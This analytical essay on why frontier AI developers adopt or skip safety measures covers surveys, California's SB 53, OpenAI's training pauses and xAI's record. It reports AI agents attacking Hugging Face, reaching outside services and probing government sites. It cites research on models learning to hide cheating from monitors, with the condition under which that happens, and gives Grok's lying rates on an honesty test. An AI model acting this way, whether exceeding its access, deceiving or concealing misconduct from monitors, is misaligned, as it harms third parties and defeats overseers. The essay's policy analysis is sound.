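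Open letters have a similar problem, because employees who don't sign may disagree, be afraid or never have seen the letter. In July 2026, 1,134 employees of AI companies asked the US government to support work on tools for deliberately pacing AI development (Stan, *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*, 2026). The letter did not ask for an immediate slowdown, and Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed it, so their staff should have been able to sign it at little risk. Even so, 267 people signed anonymously, according to a copy of the list (akrolsmir, *Pacing the Frontier*, 2026). The number of signatures is therefore only a minimum for how many staff support the idea.

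Some polls reach a much wider group. Mousicos (2026), in *AI Workers Are Staying Silent on Safety in Meetings*, reports a Movchan Agency poll in which 82% of "AI workers" had kept quiet about a concern in a meeting because speaking up felt professionally risky. The question covered concerns about capability and accuracy as well as safety, so the 82% could include people who only doubted a sales claim. Readers would also need to know where the respondents worked and how the agency found them before applying the figure to frontier developers. O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026), in *What are AI researchers worried about?*, surveyed a larger sample of more than 4,000 AI researchers, but most researchers have no direct knowledge of how a particular frontier developer makes its decisions.

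Questionnaires that companies complete about themselves are official statements and deserve the same scrutiny as a press release. The Future of Life Institute (2025) asked companies about their whistleblower policies. OpenAI linked to a public policy, and Zhipu AI, now called Z.ai, preferred not to answer. xAI said it had a policy but kept it private because it applied only to xAI employees. That is a weak reason, since OpenAI had published a policy for its own staff. Such answers can help establish whether a policy exists, but finding out whether staff trust it requires asking them.

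### How much the missing answers matter

Suppose 500 of a company's 5,000 employees answer a survey, and 350 of them (70%) say that the company skipped a test because of competition. If none of the other 4,500 employees agree, the share among all staff is 7%. If all of them agree, it is 97%.

This range is always as wide as the share of staff who did not answer, which is 90 percentage points here. The usual margin of error for 500 answers, about 4 points, applies only if the respondents are a random sample of the staff. With 70% of respondents blaming competition, the survey alone could prove that a majority held this view only if more than 71% of all staff answered.

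An analyst can narrow the range with an explicit assumption. Suppose that employees who blame competition are between half and twice as likely to answer as their colleagues. The odds among respondents are 7 to 3, so the odds among all staff lie between 7 to 6 and 14 to 3, which means that between 54% and 82% of all staff blame competition. The majority disappears only if those who blame competition are at least 2.3 times as likely to answer, which is quite possible if the company's critics run the survey.

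Researchers would do better to pursue fewer people more persistently. If they chose 100 employees at random and persuaded 80 to answer, the same 70% would give a range of 56% to 76%, plus about ten points either way for chance. They would need a list of staff, which usually requires the company's cooperation, and a way to track who had answered without revealing what anyone said.

### Questions that would separate the explanations

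It is more useful to ask employees what they have seen and what they expect their managers to do if circumstances change than to ask them why the company skipped a test. Most answers to the second question would be theories, even if everyone responded.

| Question | How to interpret the answer |
|---|---|
| Would your company adopt the measure if its closest rival did so first? What if every rival did? | Yes to either suggests that competition is decisive |
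| Would it adopt the measure if someone else paid the full cost? | Yes suggests direct cost |
| Would managers let trained testers start tomorrow if they were available? | Yes suggests lack of staff |
| What result would convince managers that the measure works, and is anyone looking for it? | A specific answer and a study in progress suggest genuine doubt |
| Has your team's estimate of the danger fallen, and what happened just before? | New evidence suggests an honest belief that the risk is low; a rival's launch suggests pressure |
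| Would managers refuse the measure even if it were free, effective and universal? | Yes suggests an objection in principle |
| Who decided against the measure, and when? | If even senior staff cannot say, oversight is more likely |

Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares the companies' position to a prisoner's dilemma. Each company does better by going ahead whether or not its rivals hold back, although all would prefer that everyone held back.

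Firm 1 in the earlier model shows how this can happen. It expects a benefit of 4 from the measure, a direct cost of 3 and a competitive loss of 5. Suppose it has five rivals and the competitive loss falls by 1 each time one of them adopts the measure. After four have adopted it, the total cost to Firm 1 is 4, which equals the benefit, so Firm 1 still gains nothing by adopting. It adopts the measure only after the fifth rival does, when the cost falls to 3. Its staff could therefore correctly say that it would not adopt the measure if only its closest rival did, even though competition is the decisive cause of its not adopting.

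If staff think that no single change would have led the developer to adopt the measure, but that two together would have, more than one cause was probably sufficient to prevent adoption. Researchers should also ask how each person knows, and report the answers of people who were present at the decision separately from those of people who heard about it or are guessing.

Some of these answers are predictions that later events can test. For example, researchers could have asked OpenAI's staff in July 2026 whether OpenAI would follow if Anthropic began watermarking text, and compared the answers with OpenAI's decision in October to leave its own watermark off by default outside the EU. If some employees had predicted that decision, their later predictions about what their leaders would do would deserve more weight.

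## What happened when laws, incidents or inspections changed the situation

Employees can only predict what their managers would do if a rival adopted a safety measure or someone else paid for it. Sometimes a law, an accident or an inspection causes such a change, and outsiders can see how the company responds. The event is a natural experiment if it changes one possible cause of non-adoption while the others stay roughly the same, so an investigator has to find out what else changed at the same time.

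### Comparing one change with another

Suppose a state makes safety reports compulsory. The developers that the law covers used to publish reports for 30% of their models and now publish them for 80%. The law may not deserve credit for the whole rise of 50 percentage points, because developers might have published more anyway. If developers outside the law's reach went from 20% to 40% over the same period, the estimate of the law's effect falls to:

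(80 − 30) − (40 − 20) = 30 percentage points

Economists call this calculation difference-in-differences. The two groups can start at different levels, but the method assumes that without the law both would have changed by the same amount. An investigator can check whether the two groups changed by similar amounts in earlier years. The estimate will be too low if the law also influences developers it does not cover, for instance if they copy a report format that has become standard.

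OpenAI's text watermark is on by default only in the EU. This is close to an ideal case for inferring cause, because the company, the technology and the month were the same inside and outside the EU. European law therefore almost certainly caused the rollout.

### What each explanation predicts

The table shows how a developer should be expected to respond if a single explanation accounts for why it has not adopted a safety measure. "Token compliance" means doing the minimum needed to meet the letter of a rule.

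| Explanation | A law covers every rival but carries little penalty | A large penalty for this company alone | Someone supplies trained staff | A serious incident occurs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fear of competitors | Adopts | Adopts if the penalty exceeds the competitive loss | No change | Adopts if the danger now looks larger than the loss |
| Direct cost | Token compliance | Adopts if the penalty exceeds the cost | No change, unless salaries were the main cost | Adopts if the danger now looks larger than the cost |
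| Doubt that the measure works | Token compliance | Token compliance | No change | Adopts if the measure would have prevented the incident |
| Belief that the risk is low | Token compliance | Token compliance | No change | Adopts soon afterwards |
| Lack of staff or skill | Still late | Still late | Adopts | Still late, or stops the risky work |
| Objection in principle | Opposes or avoids the law | Contests the penalty | No change | No change |
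| Oversight | Adopts once somebody notices the law | Adopts quickly | Little change | Adopts quickly |

Real laws usually cover many rivals and add a penalty at the same time, so they seldom fit one column. In the earlier model, a firm that faces a penalty P for leaving the measure out adopts it if the benefit plus the penalty exceeds the direct cost plus the competitive loss (B + P > c + L). A law that covers every rival removes L. Firm 1 would then adopt the measure without any penalty, but Firm 2 would not, because its direct cost of 5 still exceeds its benefit of 4. If the same law carries a penalty of 2, both adopt. Someone who sees only the law with the penalty can't tell whether competition alone had been holding a firm back.

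Fast adoption is better evidence against a lack of skill. If a company said it could not do the work and then did it within weeks of a deadline, it could probably have done it sooner. This inference is weaker if the company had long warning and used the time to hire people.

No law so far has completely removed the competitive disadvantage of adopting safety measures. Axios reports that American developers and policymakers fear a unilateral slowdown would let China take the lead in AI. Even under a law that covered every company in the United States, a developer could still fear foreign rivals, so its refusal to do more than the law required would not rule out competition as the reason.

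### Whistleblower policies before and after SB 53

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, bans retaliation against staff who report catastrophic risks. According to ZwillGen, a law firm, frontier developers may not adopt rules that stop these employees from disclosing a danger to public safety or a violation of the law. Large developers must also tell employees about their rights, set up an anonymous way to report, and keep whistleblowers informed of progress (Data Privacy and Security Insider, 2025). These protections do not apply to contractors because legislators removed contractors from the bill (California State Assembly analysis).

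In mid-2025, OpenAI was the only one of six leading developers with a public whistleblower policy. By June 2026 Anthropic had published one too, but Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had not, so the number among the five large American developers rose from one to two. Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek, Mistral and Z.ai can serve as a rough comparison group. None had a public policy in June 2026, and presumably none had one a year earlier. Difference-in-differences gives an effect of 20 percentage points, but this reflects a single decision by Anthropic, which it might have made without the law.

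SB 53 requires developers to have a working channel for complaints but not to publish the policy behind it, so the small change is not evidence that companies are ignoring the law. Google and Meta may have done everything the law requires and told only their own staff.

That makes their silence more informative than it was in 2025. A company that has already set up the channel and explained it to employees could put the document on its website with almost no extra work or expense. Lack of staff is no longer a plausible obstacle either, and publication seems unlikely to lose a developer customers or delay a model. More likely, managers see little benefit in publishing, their lawyers would prefer not to give critics a text to quote, or nobody has raised the question.

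### Anthropic's compliance document

SB 53 also introduced fines of up to $1 million for breaking promises that had been voluntary. Only the Attorney General can sue for these fines, according to Public.Law's copy of the relevant part of the statute, *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15*. Tyler Johnston, the founder of the Midas Project, told Fortune (2026) that the law set a very low minimum standard, because a company adopts a plan of its choice, can change it when necessary, and only has to follow it and be honest about it.

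A developer in this position can reduce its legal risk by promising less. Gallagher argues that Anthropic designed its Frontier Compliance Framework, which is much thinner than its Responsible Scaling Policy, to be easy to pass, so an auditor would probably find the company in compliance. On this view, Anthropic supported a law that would hold developers to their commitments, then made very few commitments that the state could enforce.

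Amodei defended the separate document as necessary for flexibility, and there is a reasonable argument for this. A safety policy that goes beyond what the law requires will contain untested ideas, and some of them will fail. If every failure could count as a violation, a cautious lawyer would advise the company to cut the policy to the legal minimum. Keeping two documents lets the company make further promises to the public while limiting its promises to the state to what it is sure it can do.

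If Anthropic split the documents to protect ambitious promises, the voluntary Responsible Scaling Policy should have remained ambitious. Within two months, Anthropic removed the promise to pause from it. This supports the critics' account, but less strongly than it appears to. SB 53 allows a company to change its framework, so Anthropic could have dropped the promise from a legally binding document too. Karnofsky had also been pressing for the new approach since February 2025, seven months before the bill became law, so SB 53 did not prompt the rewrite.

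The fine is too small to be a likely motive. Gallagher puts Anthropic's revenue in early 2026 at nearly $20 billion a year, so the company earned the $1 million maximum fine about every 26 minutes. Legislators had lowered the maximum from $10 million, but even that was less than five hours' revenue. A thin framework also protects against an official finding that a company known for caution had broken its own rules, which would be far more damaging than the fine.

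### Signing and refusing the EU Code

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI signed the safety chapter of the EU Code of Practice, which normally requires signatories to bring in independent evaluators for each new frontier model. Meta refused to sign. This split looks like a better natural experiment, but in June 2026 there was public evidence that Meta used outside testers before release and none that xAI did.

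Signing was therefore a poor guide to what developers did, at least for this measure. Signing was voluntary, and a developer that already did most of what the Code required could sign without changing much. Meta refused to sign, but the EU AI Act still imposes the underlying duties on it, so comparing Meta with the signatories would underestimate the law's effect. xAI may have relied on one of the Code's exceptions or used testers without disclosing it.

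Enforcement was not due to start until August 2026, a year after the Code came into use. During that year, the main Western developers had shared duties and little risk of a penalty, which is close to the situation in the first column of the table. A company held back only by competition with its Western rivals should have adopted the missing measures then, provided it trusted the others to do the same. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all used outside testers by June 2026, but this counts as a response to the Code only if they started or expanded the testing after signing.

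### OpenAI's two training pauses

In the summer and autumn of 2026, OpenAI twice stopped training its most capable models after AI agents it was testing or training reached external systems without permission. The table draws on OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), Kahn's *OpenAI pauses training a second time* (2026) and Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

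| | First pause | Second pause |
|---|---|---|
| Incident | Agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face in July | An agent contacted an outside service on 20 September |
| Dates | Two weeks, starting in late July | Announced on 25 September, over by 1 October |
| What stopped | Reinforcement learning on the latest models meant for release | Training, and all other running, of the most capable models |
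| Stated reason | Monitoring, alignment and security had to keep ahead of the models' abilities | The incident had exposed a gap in OpenAI's network controls |
| Condition for restarting | Each kind of work had to be safe to resume | OpenAI had to confirm the repair and attack the system again to test it |

The first pause was partial. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*, reported that smaller training runs and work on customer products continued. OpenAI's largest planned run was still on hold on 18 August, according to the same report. The second pause lasted at least six days, or eleven if it began on the day of the incident.

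A separate slowdown concerned Astra, which OpenAI had not yet released. On 7 August the company said it "cannot rule out" that the model had reached the Critical level in cybersecurity. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that OpenAI's own safety framework then required it to slow development until safeguards were ready. OpenAI began rolling Astra out about a month later, in early September, as the first model it rated Critical, according to Fortune (2026).

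Forlini reports that OpenAI told reporters its new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically". The order of events suggests that the first pause was such a reaction, because OpenAI stopped some work immediately after the attack and paused training in late July, before it announced its finding about Astra. The Astra results better explain why so much work was still on hold in mid-August.

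### Why the safeguards were missing before July

OpenAI says that before the attack it concentrated its monitoring on the work it considered most dangerous and did not cover every run in which a model could use tools. After the attack, it extended monitoring to all reinforcement learning and all evaluations with tools for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. It estimates that this takes computing power equal to about 20% of what the monitored models use.

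OpenAI had the wider system working within weeks, so a simple lack of skill does not explain the earlier gap well. But the company described substantial engineering work and long delays, and many of Astra's training and test runs had to wait until engineers moved them to more secure systems. OpenAI could probably have done the same work in the spring, but only by taking engineers away from something else.

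The main change in July was that OpenAI raised its estimate of the danger. Monitoring did not become cheaper, and no law required OpenAI's rivals to do the same. When a company adopts a measure because it now expects a larger benefit, its earlier, lower estimate was a decisive cause of non-adoption. This is consistent with a belief that the risk was low, or with an oversight if nobody had thought carefully about the unmonitored runs.

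Competition could also have been decisive. Firm 3 in the earlier model had a benefit of 4, a direct cost of 1 and a competitive loss of 3.5, so it narrowly declined to adopt the measure. If an accident doubles its estimate of the benefit to 8, it adopts even though its rivals have done nothing. But it would also have adopted before the accident if the same rule had applied to its rivals. Observers who conclude from OpenAI's response that competition had never mattered are wrongly looking for a single cause.

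The accident also made further accidents more expensive for OpenAI, apart from the harm to others. Forlini cites experts who say the computing power used to investigate the attack probably cost between $4 million and $15 million, several times the maximum fine for one violation of SB 53. Even a company that cared only about money would have had good reason to improve its monitoring.

The evidence from inspection is ambiguous in the same way. OpenAI widened its internal monitoring after outside testers found gaps in it, but it may equally have overlooked those gaps or been unwilling to pay for full coverage.

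### Whether a pause by one company helps anyone

In February 2026, Anthropic removed its promise to pause, and Kaplan argued that stopping the company's training would help nobody. According to the new policy, quoted by Axios, if one developer paused to put safety measures in place while others moved ahead without strong ones, the result "could result in a world that is less safe". Six months later, OpenAI paused some of its training after an autonomous cyberattack, which is roughly the situation the policy describes. Altman wrote that the whole field would have to agree on safety standards, but that OpenAI "will act unilaterally in the meantime" (ABC News, *OpenAI pauses some AI training after autonomous cyberattack*, 2026).

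Each time OpenAI paused, it had a particular fault to fix, decided for itself when the fix was good enough, and expected to resume within weeks. An open-ended pause instead lasts until something outside the company changes, such as the science of alignment, government policy or the behaviour of rivals. Karnofsky says Anthropic's old promise could have required such a pause, perhaps for years.

A pause of years would set a company back far more than a pause of two weeks. If each week without training caused half a unit of competitive loss, a two-week stop would cause a loss of 1 unit and a year's pause a loss of 26. A company that expected a benefit of 4 units from stopping would agree to the two-week stop but refuse the year's pause, even if its concern for safety were the same in both cases. OpenAI's two-week pause is therefore poor evidence that Anthropic could have borne the competitive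 loss from pausing for years.

Safety measures also differ in how much their benefits depend on rivals. When OpenAI secures its own test environments, its agents become less likely to attack other companies, whatever Anthropic or Google does. A pause meant to prevent a catastrophe that any leading developer could cause achieves much less if the others continue. Kaplan's argument about competitors is plausible for that kind of catastrophe, but wrong for dangers that a developer can reduce by itself. It does not explain why Anthropic gave up its promise of an open-ended pause without keeping a narrower promise to stop for repairs.

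The first stop did not fully succeed, since an agent reached an outside service again in September. Kahn concludes that the improvements after the Hugging Face attack were insufficient. But the second incident was much smaller, and before it OpenAI had reported no such activity after 20 July. Even a partial fix can justify losing two weeks of training.

The more troubling possibility is that competition leads a developer to end a pause too early. Condon (2026) reported in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* that OpenAI said it would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards" and expected to pause again in future. The company deserves credit for naming conditions before it resumed, but it also judged whether it had met them, at a time when it fell further behind its competitors with every extra day.

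### The calls for a slowdown in September

Between the two pauses, the heads of both companies asked for a general slowdown. Amodei published an essay warning that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of AI agents might be able to take over the entire internet. Altman and Elon Musk agreed that the industry needed to pace its development. *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development* (Berkowitz, 2026) also quotes a critic, the venture capitalist Chamath Palihapitiya, who read the essay as a case for stopping open-source AI and concentrating power in Anthropic.

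A company that would slow down if its rivals did should ask for a rule that covers them all, so the calls for such a rule are consistent with competition being the decisive cause. They are also consistent with a wish to look responsible during a week of public anger, or to protect a lead over rivals. Altman's company had begun to release its most dangerous model only days before. This doesn't prove hypocrisy, because a developer that truly feared its competitors would do the same until a common rule existed.

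The division between what Anthropic offered to do alone and what it wanted everyone to do is more useful. It promised to give outside evaluators the same access as employees whether or not other developers did. This is a relatively small burden and does not delay a model. The slowdown would be a large burden, and Anthropic made it conditional on coordination. Firm 1 would split its offers this way, but so would a company that wanted credit for easy measures.

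The details of the proposed rules are slightly more informative. Anthropic's head of public policy called for a national law that would require tests of frontier models and let the government block unsafe ones. She also called for a ban on selling the most advanced chips to China. The first proposal is better evidence of sincerity because it would restrict the companies with the most advanced models, including Anthropic, while the second would burden Anthropic's rivals but not Anthropic.

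Asking for a rule also carries little risk if nobody expects the government to make one. Condon reports that two weeks later, President Trump said the United States would not be "putting on brakes". The companies could not easily make a private agreement instead. Felstead (2026) had warned in June, in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, that antitrust law might prevent it. The absence of a joint pause is therefore weak evidence that Amodei and Altman did not want one.

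### Anticipation and simultaneous changes

Companies can respond to a law before it takes effect. SB 53 became law in September 2025, and Anthropic published its compliance document just before the January deadline. A comparison of practice in December and February would miss that response. A comparison starting in mid-2025 would include it, but the EU Code came into use during the same months and could also explain any change.

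Even more changed at once in the summer of 2026. Anthropic and Meta disclosed attacks by their own models, which left no unaffected group of developers to compare with OpenAI. More than a thousand employees of AI companies had just called for tools to pace development. Fortune (2026) reported in late July that the federal government had spent two months restricting and selectively permitting the release of frontier systems. The Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* announced that 15 states were demanding answers from the company. OpenAI told the White House in advance that it planned to delay Astra. An official there said the delay was voluntary, but a company that needs the government's goodwill may do what it expects officials to want without being asked.

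The effects of danger and publicity are particularly hard to separate in the July incident. *Fixed or just hidden?* (Hochberg, 2026), a paper on how AI systems respond to penalties, reports that OpenAI recognised the attackers as its own agents only after Hugging Face had made the incident public. OpenAI therefore learned of the danger and faced the embarrassment at almost the same time.

The second pause would distinguish between them better if it began before anyone outside OpenAI knew of the incident. On the day OpenAI disclosed it, one of its staff wrote that use of the most capable models "remains stopped", which suggests the pause began earlier. However, Condon places the decision to pause a few hours after OpenAI disclosed other incidents involving government websites.

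At the end of September, California served a subpoena on OpenAI as part of a formal investigation, according to the California Attorney General's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). Duball's *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices* mentions reports of a wider federal inquiry in the same week. The state sued in mid-November. The California Attorney General's *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026) says the suit alleges that OpenAI misled the public and knowingly developed and tested advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring. AP's *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit* (2026) reports that the suit accuses the company of making deceptive claims about safety.

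The lawsuit cannot have caused changes that OpenAI made in August and September, but the prospect of a lawsuit might have. California's allegation that OpenAI acted "knowingly" is also a claim about the cause, since it rules out oversight and a sincere belief that the safeguards were adequate, but California has yet to prove it. If the case produces internal records from before July, they will be better evidence on this point than anything OpenAI has done since.

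### Compliance on paper and concealment

A company can satisfy a law without changing its practice, and SB 53 makes this hard for outsiders to detect. Large developers send the state summaries of risk from internal use, but these are confidential, according to the California State Assembly. The state must publish annual reports from January 2027, but ZwillGen explains that the one on safety incidents will contain only anonymous, combined figures. Those figures may show whether the industry is reporting more, but not which company changed.

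Penalties can also lead people to hide violations. Hochberg gives a precise version of this worry, but his mathematical model is about AI systems in training and does not model developers. In it, a monitor catches open cheating with one probability and hidden cheating with a lower one, and the system loses its reward whenever the monitor catches it. Training then favours hidden cheating over open cheating if

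probability of catching open cheating − probability of catching hidden cheating > cost of hiding

with the cost measured as a share of the reward. Whether the system stops cheating altogether depends on what honest work would earn.

A company that calculated its expected fines would face a similar choice, though it is not a system that learns by trial and error. Suppose the state would discover an open violation 60% of the time and a hidden one 20% of the time. With a fine of $1 million, hiding the violation saves $400,000 on average. A large developer would need many employees to keep quiet, and it would risk far more than the fine if one of them spoke. Whistleblower protections discourage concealment by making hidden violations more likely to be discovered. But discovery could also lead to lawsuits and the loss of investors and customers, so keeping a violation secret may be worth much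 more than $400,000.

There is some evidence that OpenAI delayed disclosing an incident, though not that it covered one up. According to a report cited by Hochberg, the company's agents took over a German wiki forum, and its leaders knew for weeks before the press revealed it. Since July, however, OpenAI has told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, according to Reuters. More reported incidents can mean that a developer's agents are behaving worse, that it is monitoring them more closely, or that it has become more willing to disclose incidents. A developer that reports none may have safe agents or may not be monitoring them.

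## xAI: telling ideology, lack of capacity and haste apart

xAI makes Grok, the chatbot on Elon Musk's social network X. SiliconANGLE's *SpaceXAI releases flagship Grok 4.6 model with advanced reasoning capabilities* (2026) reports that the company changed its name to SpaceXAI in July 2026, after Musk's rocket company SpaceX bought it. It still uses both names.

At least three explanations could account for xAI's safety record, and more than one may have been sufficient on its own. If the explanation is ideology, Musk regards many safeguards as censorship and would reject them even if they took no money or effort to adopt. If it is lack of capacity, xAI has too few people who can do safety work. If it is haste, xAI, a late entrant, cuts that work short to catch up with its rivals.

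The Future of Life Institute's reviewers gave xAI an F in July 2026, a grade we would expect whether the cause was ideology, lack of capacity or haste. Individual measures are more informative. A developer that objects to censorship has a reason to leave out filters, but no reason to publish a safety report late, since a report doesn't restrict what anyone can say. A developer in a hurry is likely to skip or postpone measures that delay a release, and one that lacks capacity is likely to do the same with measures that need specialists.

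### What Musk and xAI have said

Musk has called AI more "dangerous than nukes" (Nolan, 2025, *Elon Musk released xAI's Grok 4 without any safety reports*). In August 2024 he wrote on X that California should probably pass SB 1047, a stricter forerunner of SB 53 that the governor later vetoed. These statements are evidence against the idea that he sees little danger in AI or opposes all safety rules. But he gave up little by supporting the bill, and he may also have done so out of fear of competitors, since it would have bound his larger rivals.

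Musk talks differently about limits on what a chatbot may produce. When the British government threatened action over Grok's sexualised images in January 2026, he accused it of wanting an excuse for censorship. He promotes Grok as "maximally truth-seeking", according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026).

The company's documents show the same attitude. xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025) says the aim is to refuse requests that show clear intent to break the law "without over-refusing sensitive or controversial queries". SpaceXAI's *Grok 4.5 Model Card* (2026) advertises "non-intrusive safeguards" and promises not to restrict any legitimate use.

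Permissiveness can also attract customers. PC Gamer's *SpaceX has listed Grok's spicy mode as a risk* reports that SpaceX warned investors about a less restrained version of Grok that it offers on purpose. A company that wanted more users would defend such a mode in the same language as one that believed in free speech, so we can't tell from these statements whether the motive is principle or profit.

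xAI has blamed Grok's best-known failures on poor control. According to PC Gamer, Musk attributed Grok's antisemitic posts to its eagerness to please and to manipulation by users. When Grok kept bringing up South African racial politics, the company blamed an "unauthorised modification". Both accounts fit lack of capacity better than ideology, but a company that had deliberately loosened its chatbot's restrictions would also have preferred to call the result an accident.

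### The limit on lying

In February 2025, xAI (2025) published a draft safety framework that covered only future models and promised an update within three months. The full version came on 20 August, about three months later than promised and six months after the deadline that companies had accepted at the Seoul summit. Ideology, lack of capacity or haste could each explain the delay.

The framework that xAI (2025) published in August set a limit on dishonesty. xAI would deploy a model only if it lied on less than half of MASK, a set of 1,000 questions. A tester first puts the model in a situation that rewards lying, then asks separately what it believes, and compares the two answers. The dishonesty rate is:

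questions on which the model contradicts a consistent belief ÷ all questions

Questions on which the model has no consistent belief therefore count as honest. If a model had no consistent belief on 200 of 1,000 questions and lied on 490 of the other 800, its dishonesty rate would be 49%, although it lied on about 61% of the questions where it could lie.

| Model | Dishonesty rate | Within the limit? |
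|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | 43% | Yes |
| Grok Code Fast 1 | 71.9% | No |
| Grok 4 Fast | 47% with reasoning, 63% without | Only with reasoning |
| Grok 4.1 | 49% with reasoning, 46% without | Yes |
| Grok 4.20 | 27%, on a modified test | Yes |
| Grok 4.5 | 0.67%, not counting role-play | xAI had withdrawn the limit |
| Grok 4.6 | 1.90%, not counting role-play | xAI had withdrawn the limit |

The figures for Grok 4 Fast come from Microsoft's *Grok 4 Fast Reasoning*, a page for customers who use the model through Microsoft. The others come from xAI's own reports. Gallagher gives 49% as Grok 4.1's honesty rate, but 49% is the rate at which it lied.

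xAI's *Grok Code Fast 1 Model Card* (2025) is dated six days after the framework. Critics describe xAI as arguing that the limit did not apply to a coding model, but the card does not mention the limit at all. xAI wrote that the score did not "currently pose serious concerns" because it did not expect people to use the model widely as a general assistant. Yet it had run the test precisely because people could use the model for general chat.

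xAI had a better argument in the model's weaker abilities. Grok Code Fast 1 solved 22.5% of the hacking challenges in one benchmark, compared with 43% for Grok 4. The framework also allowed for releases whose benefits outweighed the risk shown by a benchmark, though xAI did not cite this clause.

Ideology explains the release poorly. A rule against lying does not put any topic off limits, and someone who wants a truth-seeking AI should like that rule more than most safety rules. xAI did suggest that the score was high partly because it had trained the model to answer everything except clearly prohibited requests. This permissive policy may help explain the score, but it does not explain why xAI released the model anyway.

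Lack of skill is also a weak explanation, since Grok 4 had met the limit. Haste fits better, because retraining the model to lie less would have interrupted a fast release schedule. xAI wrote in its launch announcement that it had "quietly released" the model under a codename the week before, so developers were using it at about the time the framework came out. xAI also promised improvements "in days rather than weeks".

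xAI may also have doubted the test. *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, a critique posted on LessWrong, argued that MASK has almost nothing to do with catastrophic misalignment. Later, xAI stopped counting answers in which the model was obviously playing a role, which is reasonable because a model that plays a dishonest salesman on request isn't deceiving anyone. But if xAI already distrusted MASK in August 2025, it is strange that it chose MASK for its only numerical limit on loss of control. One possible reason is that it needed a number quickly.

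The claim that honesty matters less in a coding model was weak, because a coding agent can falsely report that it has fixed a bug. By July 2026 xAI had its own test for this, and it reported that Grok 4.5 did better than rival models.

Grok 4.1 passed very narrowly. With 1,000 questions, chance alone could move a score of 49% by about three points either way. xAI might have trained the model until it passed, or it might have been lucky. xAI wrote that honesty training had reduced lying, but both versions of Grok 4.1 lied more than Grok 4.

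xAI (2026) dropped this limit and every other numerical one in the framework that took effect on 30 June 2026. Grok 4.20 had met the limit in April with a score of 27%, so a failing model does not explain the change. Legal exposure under SB 53 and the EU AI Act is a better explanation, because an exact limit makes a violation easy to prove.

The change makes xAI's later claims hard to check. SpaceXAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card* (2026) reports that the model's knowledge of dangerous biology and chemistry was below the framework's thresholds, but the framework no longer gives figures for those thresholds.

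### Late reports and missing staff

xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025 without a safety report, though Nolan reports that the company said it had run internal evaluations. xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) is dated 20 August. In 2026, Grok 4.5 launched on 8 July and its card followed on 14 July. The Grok 4.6 card is dated 12 August, the day the model was released.

The shrinking delay suggests that xAI became better at this work, or that SB 53 made it hurry. Competition may explain the lapse in July 2026, although the evidence is a single launch. Park (2026), in *SpaceXAI Ships Grok 4.5 at $2/$6*, reported that Grok 4.5 reached the public on the same day as OpenAI's GPT-5.6. If xAI released the model early to match OpenAI, the card would have come late as a result.

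The reports also contained mistakes. In November 2025 xAI disclosed that, for earlier models, it had run a supposedly multilingual refusal test only in English. Five days after publishing the Grok 4.6 card, it published corrections, to its credit, to four sets of results, including those on honesty and self-harm. Mistakes like these are more likely when a team has too few people or too little time, and they have no obvious connection with ideology.

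The institute found "no evidence of a meaningful safety team" at xAI. But xAI did not answer the institute's 2026 questionnaire, and xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) describes safety work. xAI penalised deception during training and ran an automated audit for sabotage and other harmful tendencies. It also gave outside evaluators an early version to test, although the institute's index records no public sign of such testing. xAI did not name the evaluators or report their findings, so outsiders cannot tell how thorough the tests were.

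xAI has also built filters against biological and chemical weapons. In its tests of Grok 4.1, the biology filter missed 3% of direct requests, but 20% when the requests included an attack designed to get past it. A company that opposed every restriction would not have built these filters, and one that had no relevant skill could not have.

Progress on other risks has been uneven. In a test of malicious tasks for AI agents, Grok 4.1 complied with 14% of the requests when it reasoned first, and Grok 4.20 complied with 30%. xAI may have skilled people but too few of them. However, SpaceX's share sale in June 2026 was the largest on record, so a lack of money was no longer a convincing reason for not hiring more. If the shortage continues, the question is why xAI has not made hiring a priority.

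### What former employees said

In February 2026 The Verge reported the accounts of two anonymous people who had left xAI. One described the company's safety organisation as dead. The other said Musk was actively trying to make Grok more unhinged because he equated safety with censorship. The same report included a complaint that xAI was stuck catching up with its competitors.

The two sources could see whether a safety team still existed, but unless Musk told them his reason, they may have inferred it from his well-known hostility to censorship. They may also have talked to each other, so their accounts are weaker evidence than two independent ones.

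xAI told the Future of Life Institute in 2025 that its employment and exit agreements contained no clauses that could deter staff from disclosing safety concerns. If that is true, the two risked less than Daniel Kokotajlo did when he refused to sign OpenAI's agreement, so their willingness to speak is weaker evidence that they were sincere.

The same answers suggest why someone might go to a journalist. xAI's human resources department ran the whistleblowing system, investigations needed management's approval, and staff could not report anonymously. By the end of 2025, xAI (2025) stated in a framework written to comply with California's law that employees could report violations of the framework anonymously.

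The testimony modestly supports ideology as the reason for weak limits on Grok's output. It gives less evidence about the reasons for late reports or the limit on lying. The complaint about catching up supports haste as an explanation.

### The image-editing restrictions of January 2026

Around New Year 2026, large numbers of X users began asking Grok to turn photos of women, and in some cases children, into sexualised images. On 9 January xAI limited image editing through Grok's account on X to paying subscribers. Indonesia and Malaysia blocked Grok over the following two days, and Ofcom, the British regulator, opened an investigation on 12 January.

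On 14 January, X announced that nobody could use the Grok account any longer to edit images of real people to show them in revealing clothing. It said it would also stop Grok from generating such images in places where they were illegal.

xAI therefore introduced restrictions within about two weeks of the outcry. The problem was not new. Dataconomy had mentioned that Grok would undress photos of women on request in its article on the missed framework deadline of 2025. The speed of the response makes lack of capacity a poor explanation for the missing safeguard. Oversight is also unlikely after such public warning.

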